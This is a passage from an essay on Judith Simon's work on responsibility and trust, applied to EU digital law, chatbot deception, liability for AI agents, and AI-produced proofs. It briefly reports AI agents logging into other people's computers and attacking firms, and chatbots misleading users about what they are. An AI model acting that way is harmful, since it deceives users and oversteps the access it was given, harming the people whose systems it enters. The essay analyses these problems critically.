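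Very large platforms and search engines also have duties that don't depend on what users read. They must assess and reduce the risks their services create, and undergo audits. The Council of the EU (2026), in the final text of its amendments to the AI Act, makes these duties the first step in assessing any AI system built into such a service. These duties are closer to the fair distribution that Simon and Shklovski wanted, because the company has to look for problems before a user complains.

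Those amendments belong to the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify EU digital law. The part on AI is now law, and it weakens a duty related to Simon's demand for digital literacy. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), companies that provide or use AI systems previously had to ensure, as best they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they only have to support staff in developing that knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level. The duty never covered the general public.

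The part on data protection is still under negotiation, and it includes a good test of Simon and Shklovski's argument. The Commission had proposed that people could accept or refuse tracking once, such as in their browser, and that websites would have to respect the choice for at least six months. This would have combined law with technical design and spared users thousands of cookie banners. The Council of the EU announced the member states' position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). They rejected the central setting, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Under their position, people would still see fewer banners, but partly because websites could set more cookies without consent. Websites would also have to wait four months before repeating a question the user had answered. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

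The rules on automated decisions come closest to Hildebrandt's demand for profiling that people can contest. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes the current rule in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as a general ban on fully automated decisions, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The ban covers decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as an automatic refusal of credit. The Commission wants to loosen this ban. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed an early Council draft that had removed the Commission's change. The existing rule applies until Parliament and the Council agree on a final text.

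People can also ask a company for the data it holds about them. In an item on netzpolitik.org's page *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), Turki mentions Uber drivers who used such requests to defend their rights as workers. Turki also mentions a study for the European Trade Union Institute, according to which the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a right to an explanation. Someone seriously affected by a decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part that a high-risk AI system played in it. The right covers systems used in areas such as hiring, education and access to essential services. It has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The amendments did not change that date because, as the law firm Steptoe (2026) explains, they don't affect the timing of provisions they don't address.

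But the EU postponed until 2 December 2027 both the rules that determine which of these systems count as high-risk and the duty to tell people that such a system is involved in decisions about them. If an employer rejects a job applicant in December 2026 on the advice of an AI system, the applicant could cite Article 86, but the employer might reply that no system is legally high-risk yet, and the applicant may not know that a system was involved. Even after December 2027, the Act's rules for high-risk systems won't apply to a private employer who uses software that was on the market before then, unless its design changes significantly.

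Even a fully working Article 86 would not help the tenant. It gives rights to people who are the subject of a decision, and a search company that ranks pages about tap water has not made a decision about the tenant in that sense. Simon was concerned with people trying to find something out, and for them the law still provides mainly a setting to switch off profiling and an explanation in the terms and conditions.

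## Applying the argument to generative AI

Simon wrote her essay about search engines, profiles and customer reviews. She has since applied its main distinction to medical software, chatbots and AI agents, and is now much more willing to name those who should answer for the harm these systems cause.

In *KI, das unbekannte Wesen* (2020), an interview for doctors in ärztliches journal, Simon explains who is responsible when a medical AI system makes a mistake. She says responsibility may shift among the people and organisations behind the software, but not to the software itself, because it cannot take responsibility. Suppose a hospital buys a program that looks for tumours in scans, then trains it further on its own patients' scans. If the program misses a tumour, Simon would ask whether the fault was already in the software or arose from the hospital's use of it. If the hospital had built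 the program itself, it would be responsible in either case.

She also says that deep-learning calculations are too complex for anyone to follow. Even if they are, investigators can sometimes divide responsibility by experiment. For example, the hospital could run the original version on the same scan. If that version misses the tumour too, the later training didn't introduce the fault.

The German Ethics Council reaches the same conclusion about machines in *Humans and Machines* (2023), a report for which Simon was spokesperson. The Council reserves action, in the strict sense, for beings that act intentionally. A machine can bring about changes that affect people, but in the Council's view it does not act and has no moral or legal responsibility. The people behind the machine have that responsibility in their various roles, sometimes as part of an institution. This is stricter than Simon's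 essay, which counted some machines as agents and called them accountable. The report shows that the conclusion doesn't depend on Simon's earlier vocabulary, though not that she had given it up, since the Council adopted the report as a body.

### Four kinds of deception

Simon's most detailed work on generative AI is *Generative AI, Quadruple Deception & Trust*, an article in the journal *Social Epistemology*. She also wrote a shorter version, the Blog of the APA's *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception*. She starts from the idea that, with few exceptions, people should trust only what is trustworthy. Deception makes it harder to tell what is. She distinguishes four kinds:

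1. People may be wrong about what they are talking to, such as when a customer takes a chatbot for a human employee.
2. They may be wrong about what an AI system can do, for example by believing that it understands them or feels empathy.
3. They may believe false content that someone made with AI, such as a faked video of a politician or a scientific paper with invented references.
4. They may misunderstand what a tool is doing, because a company has built generative AI into software that people use to find things.

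The kinds can occur together. A client who believes a chatbot is a human psychotherapist will probably also expect it to care about them. Simon argues that most forms of therapy depend on the relationship between client and therapist, which a program cannot provide by producing the right sentences. She grants that a strict behaviourist, who thinks only the therapist's observable behaviour matters, could disagree.

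Telling people that they are talking to a machine does not always end this kind of deception. In the 1960s, users of Joseph Weizenbaum's simple chatbot ELIZA credited it with intelligence and empathy even when they knew it was a program. Simon considers it obvious that current AI systems have neither consciousness nor empathy. Her 2015 essay left open what machines might later be capable of, and the word "current" preserves some of that openness. But her argument about trust requires only that a chatbot's fluent expressions of sympathy would convince many users, whether or not it had any consciousness or empathy.

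Deception can also reduce trust that people ought to keep. Someone who discovers that a bank's friendly adviser was a chatbot may expect less of chatbots, which would be an improvement. But they may also stop trusting the bank, or become suspicious of everyone they write to online. Similarly, people who have seen many faked videos may start to doubt real ones. The responsible knower of Simon's 2015 essay, who checks sources and revises beliefs, can then make the mistake of trusting too much or too little.

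According to the abstract in Universität Hamburg's *Newly published* (2025), Simon ends the article with duties for those who design and deploy generative AI, for its governance, and for public discourse about it. The duties for public discourse are new. For example, a chief executive who tells an interviewer that a chatbot understands its users makes it harder for listeners to judge how far to trust the chatbot, even though the software hasn't changed.

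### Does a chatbot retrieve anything?

To support her claim about search tools, Simon argues that a search engine finds existing texts, while a language model generates new text from patterns in its training data. She worries that once companies build language models into email programs, she won't be certain that a message she "finds" existed before she searched for it.

This was a good description of ChatGPT when it appeared in 2022. In Max-Planck-Gesellschaft's *Die Grundlagen der KI-Systeme sind wackelig*, the computer scientist Krishna Gummadi explains that the model then produced every answer from what its network had stored, so it either failed to answer questions about current events or made something up. Models now decide when to call other tools. A typical AI search therefore does retrieve information. The model sends queries to a search engine, reads some of the pages returned,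 and writes an answer with links to them.

Simon's distinction still applies to the last step. Suppose the tenant who worried about the tap water asks an AI search tool, which finds the water company's test results and summarises them. The results existed before the search, but the summary is new, and no chemist at the water company has approved it. It might leave out that the tests covered a different district. The tenant can open the link and check, which an answer from the 2022 model would not have allowed. But the summary is useful mainly because it saves people from reading the page. Gummadi's interview also raises the problem of what happens if a tool gives the chatbot nonsense.

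Simon also says that when generative AI gets something right, this is a matter of "epistemic luck", because the model works with probabilities. That is too strong, since a weather service works with probabilities too, and nobody calls its forecasts lucky if they are right year after year. Pritchard offers a better test in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, where he argues that generative AI is an unsafe source and that trusting it is therefore not a route to knowledge. Roughly, a source is safe if what it tells people could not easily have been false. But whether an AI system passes this test depends on the system and the question. A current model will name the capital of France correctly almost every time but may be much less dependable about the history of a small village, and the two answers may sound equally confident. Users then have trouble telling which answers are dependable, which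 is a problem for trust even if most of the answers are right.

### Deception without a deceiver

Philosophers usually say that deceiving someone requires an intention to mislead them. Simon drops this requirement for three reasons. Deception can do the same damage whether or not anyone intended it, intent is often impossible to establish, and a definition that doesn't require intent makes it easier to hold developers responsible.

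She compares this with discrimination law, which distinguishes disparate treatment, where an employer intends to discriminate, from disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages one group regardless of intent. The standard American case on disparate impact is *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A power company required a high-school diploma and certain test scores for its better jobs, which excluded far more Black than white workers. The Supreme Court ruled against the company because the requirements had no demonstrated connection to job performance, without finding that the company had intended to discriminate. Simon wants to judge AI companies similarly, by what their products lead people to believe.

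This is consistent with her 2015 premise that responsibility requires intentionality, provided that "intentionality" means a general capacity and not a particular plan. The premise was about who can be responsible, while the new claim is about what they can be responsible for. A developer can be responsible for misleading users unintentionally, like the negligent driver in Simon's earlier example. The chatbot can itself deceive the user, in Simon's broad sense, while the responsibility belongs entirely to the people and companies behind it.

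This leaves open how much a developer must have done wrong. Simon concludes that technology companies should answer for harm that results from "ill intent or negligence". Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, but disparate impact doesn't require carelessness, since an employer can choose a test carefully and still lose in court. Suppose a company labels its chatbot clearly, tests the label on thousands of people and corrects every problem it finds, but a few users still believe they are writing to a human. Under a negligence standard, the company has probably done enough. Simon's analogy suggests it might still be responsible, and she doesn't choose between the two standards.

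The law she borrows from is also more limited than her argument. An American employer can defend a practice that has a disparate impact by showing that the job requires it. When Congress introduced compensatory and punitive damages for job discrimination in 1991, it limited them to intentional cases. In other cases, workers can still get back pay or an order to change the practice. So the law recognises a wrong without intent but treats it as less serious. Simon says that intent affects how blameworthy an action is, and the same approach seems the natural way to reconcile that remark with the rest of her argument.

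Simon considers the objection that her definition blurs the line between being deceived and making a mistake. She admits that it does, but thinks the ethical benefits justify this. In her view, those with more power have more responsibility for what they do and neglect to do. This is a reason to hold AI companies to a high standard, but it doesn't help anyone tell a deception from a mistake. If a user ignores a large notice and takes a chatbot for a person, it would be odd to say that the company deceived them.

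It should be possible to keep the distinction without bringing intent back, by asking whether the product's design made the false belief likely in a reasonably attentive user. A human name, a photograph and artificial typing pauses would count against the company, and a clear notice would count for it. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. It requires providers, whatever their intent, to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, wants stricter standards for AI-generated content than for what humans say. Tarsney calls a statement deceptive if it leads people away from what they would believe under better conditions, such as with more information and time to think. This definition covers misleading answers as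 well as misleading product design, and applying it doesn't require finding intentions in a machine.

### The charge of negligence

Simon made the accusation more specific in Deutschlandfunk's *KI-Entwicklung verlangsamen reicht nicht, man muss sie zuerst sicherer machen* (2026), a radio interview of 16 September, where she called AI developers negligent for connecting powerful systems to the internet. She said that slowing development was not enough and that the systems had to be made safer first. A month later she told Bergt (2026), in *Wie gefährlich ist KI wirklich?*, that AI is certainly a danger, but not in the way people usually present it.

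The companies' own warnings help her case, because a developer who has told the public that a technology is dangerous can hardly say later that nobody could have foreseen the harm. But negligence also requires that a careful developer would have acted differently. An AI search tool needs an internet connection to find the water company's test results, and few people would call it careless to provide one. The charge of negligence is more convincing against a developer who, without adequate controls, lets a system log in to other people's computers and change things there.

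Simon also discussed firms that use AI agents in an interview with the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* of 23 September, on preventing AI models from attacking companies and private individuals. Universität Hamburg lists it under the headline that firms must be liable for what they delegate to AI agents. This extends her 2020 answer that either the manufacturer or the user might be responsible for a mistake. A firm that gives an agent access to its accounts has made its own decision, even if it didn't choose what the agent did next.

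*Schäden durch KI-Agenten* (2026) reports that in November she went further and suggested prison sentences for chief executives, since hackers face prison for breaking into computer systems while people shrug when AI agents do the same. But unlike a hacker, a chief executive may not have intended the break-in. German criminal law punishes negligence only where a statute expressly provides for it, and the offence of gaining unauthorised access to data requires intent. Parliament would need to create a new offence and specify what a chief executive should have done to prevent the break-in. Her argument from disparate impact couldn't justify such an offence, because it supports making companies answer for effects, not imprisoning people who had taken reasonable care.

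Still, aiming at the top of the company avoids a common injustice. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes current management guidance for firms to name a human owner for every AI agent. The named owner may be an employee who did not design the agent, cannot fully inspect it and has little power to stop it, so this guidance can differ from what Simon and the Ethics Council recommend, though it may sound similar. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In an interview study that SmarterArticles cites, 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management described AI systems whose decisions they had to explain and defend. On Simon's principle about power, the person held responsible should be someone who could have changed the outcome.

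SmarterArticles also mentions a Harvard group that would settle liability without first deciding what an AI agent is responsible for. The group proposes to sort agents much as medieval English law sorted dogs, foxes and wolves, so that liability falls on whoever actually controls the agent. Nobody had to decide whether a dog was morally responsible before making its owner pay for a dead sheep. This approach puts accountability first, meaning that someone has to answer and pay for harm. It fits Simon's view well because it only requires treating the machine as the source of the damage. But it works better for damage than for knowledge, because if a chatbot's wrong answer spreads through a hundred websites, it may be hard to say who was in control.

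### Trusting science that uses AI

Inkeri Koskinen, a philosopher of science, thinks AI has created a problem for knowledge that liability would not solve. *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (2024) starts from scientists' dependence on colleagues whose work they cannot check. A climate researcher may use results from a chemist, who uses measurements from an engineer. On a widely accepted view, this dependence requires trust, not just reliance, and only agents who can answer for what they do can appropriately be trusted. An AI system is not such an agent. If its workings are also opaque to everyone, no scientist can take full responsibility for what it contributes, and colleagues who use the results have no one they can appropriately trust for that part of the work.

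This is close to Simon's position but more worrying, because Simon says that the people behind the machine must take responsibility and Koskinen doubts that they can. Uwe Peters replied in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem* (2024) that much AI-based science can do without opaque models. That helps only where a transparent model works about as well. Another possible reply is that people can take responsibility for things they don't fully understand. Psychiatrists prescribed lithium for decades without knowing exactly how it works, and could defend this by pointing to trials. A scientist could similarly vouch for an opaque model after testing it thoroughly on known cases. But those tests justify relying on the model only for new cases that resemble the known ones, so Koskinen's problem remains most serious where scientists use AI to discover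 something that nobody can yet check.

In *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), Rico Hauswald gives the machine itself a larger role. He argues that AI systems might count as epistemic authorities, sources whose judgement on a subject deserves deference from people who know less. The usual objection is that an authority has to testify, which requires intentions. Hauswald replies that there are other ways to understand authority. If he is right, a person could be justified in deferring to a system that cannot be responsible for anything. This doesn't refute Simon, but it separates being worth believing from being answerable for what one says, which usually go together in human experts.

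### Who vouches for a machine's proof?

Mathematics is a good test of these ideas, because AI systems now prove important results and computers can check the proofs. For example, an AI system could refute a well-known hypothesis about how long computers need to solve a certain kind of logic puzzle, and provide a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

A computer scientist who wants to rely on this result might ask who vouches for it. On Simon's view, neither the AI that produced the proof nor Lean can take responsibility for it. But Lean's check is excellent evidence that the proof is correct, so nobody has to trust the AI, and it doesn't matter that nobody can follow how the AI found the proof. Koskinen's broken chain is therefore much less of a problem here than for an opaque model that predicts, say, which molecule will make a good drug.

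But Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement it was given. Someone still has to confirm that this statement means the same as the hypothesis researchers had been discussing. If the formal definition of an algorithm accidentally allowed unlimited work in a single step, Lean could accept a correct proof of something uninteresting. Taking responsibility here means checking the definitions, saying publicly that they have been checked, and answering questions about them. A person can do this without being able to find the proof, or even follow all of it. If somebody later found a simpler proof, anyone who worked through it could vouch for the result from their own understanding.

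Whose name belongs on the paper is a separate question. Mathematicians could reserve authorship for humans, or they could list the company that built the AI model, or the model itself, as the author. Each practice would make some sense, but a byline traditionally both gives credit for finding the result and identifies someone who will answer for it.

Crediting a proof to a model may be accurate, but it leaves readers not knowing who will correct an error. If the proof is credited to a company, readers know who is responsible for corrections, since a company can investigate and withdraw a paper, but they may not learn whether anyone there compared the formal statement with the original problem. Crediting a person gives readers someone to ask, but it is misleading if that person only typed in the question.

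Medical researchers had a similar problem with large teams long before generative AI. In *When Authorship Fails*, Rennie, Yank and Emanuel (1997) proposed replacing authors with contributors and guarantors. Each paper would describe what its contributors did, and the guarantors would answer for the whole. A mathematics paper could likewise record that an AI model found the argument and name a person who guarantees that the formal statement is the right one. Readers would then know whom to ask, even if mathematicians still disagreed about whether a machine deserves credit. The guarantor would need enough time to check the definitions and enough authority to delay publication, because a junior employee with neither could only take the blame for mistakes.
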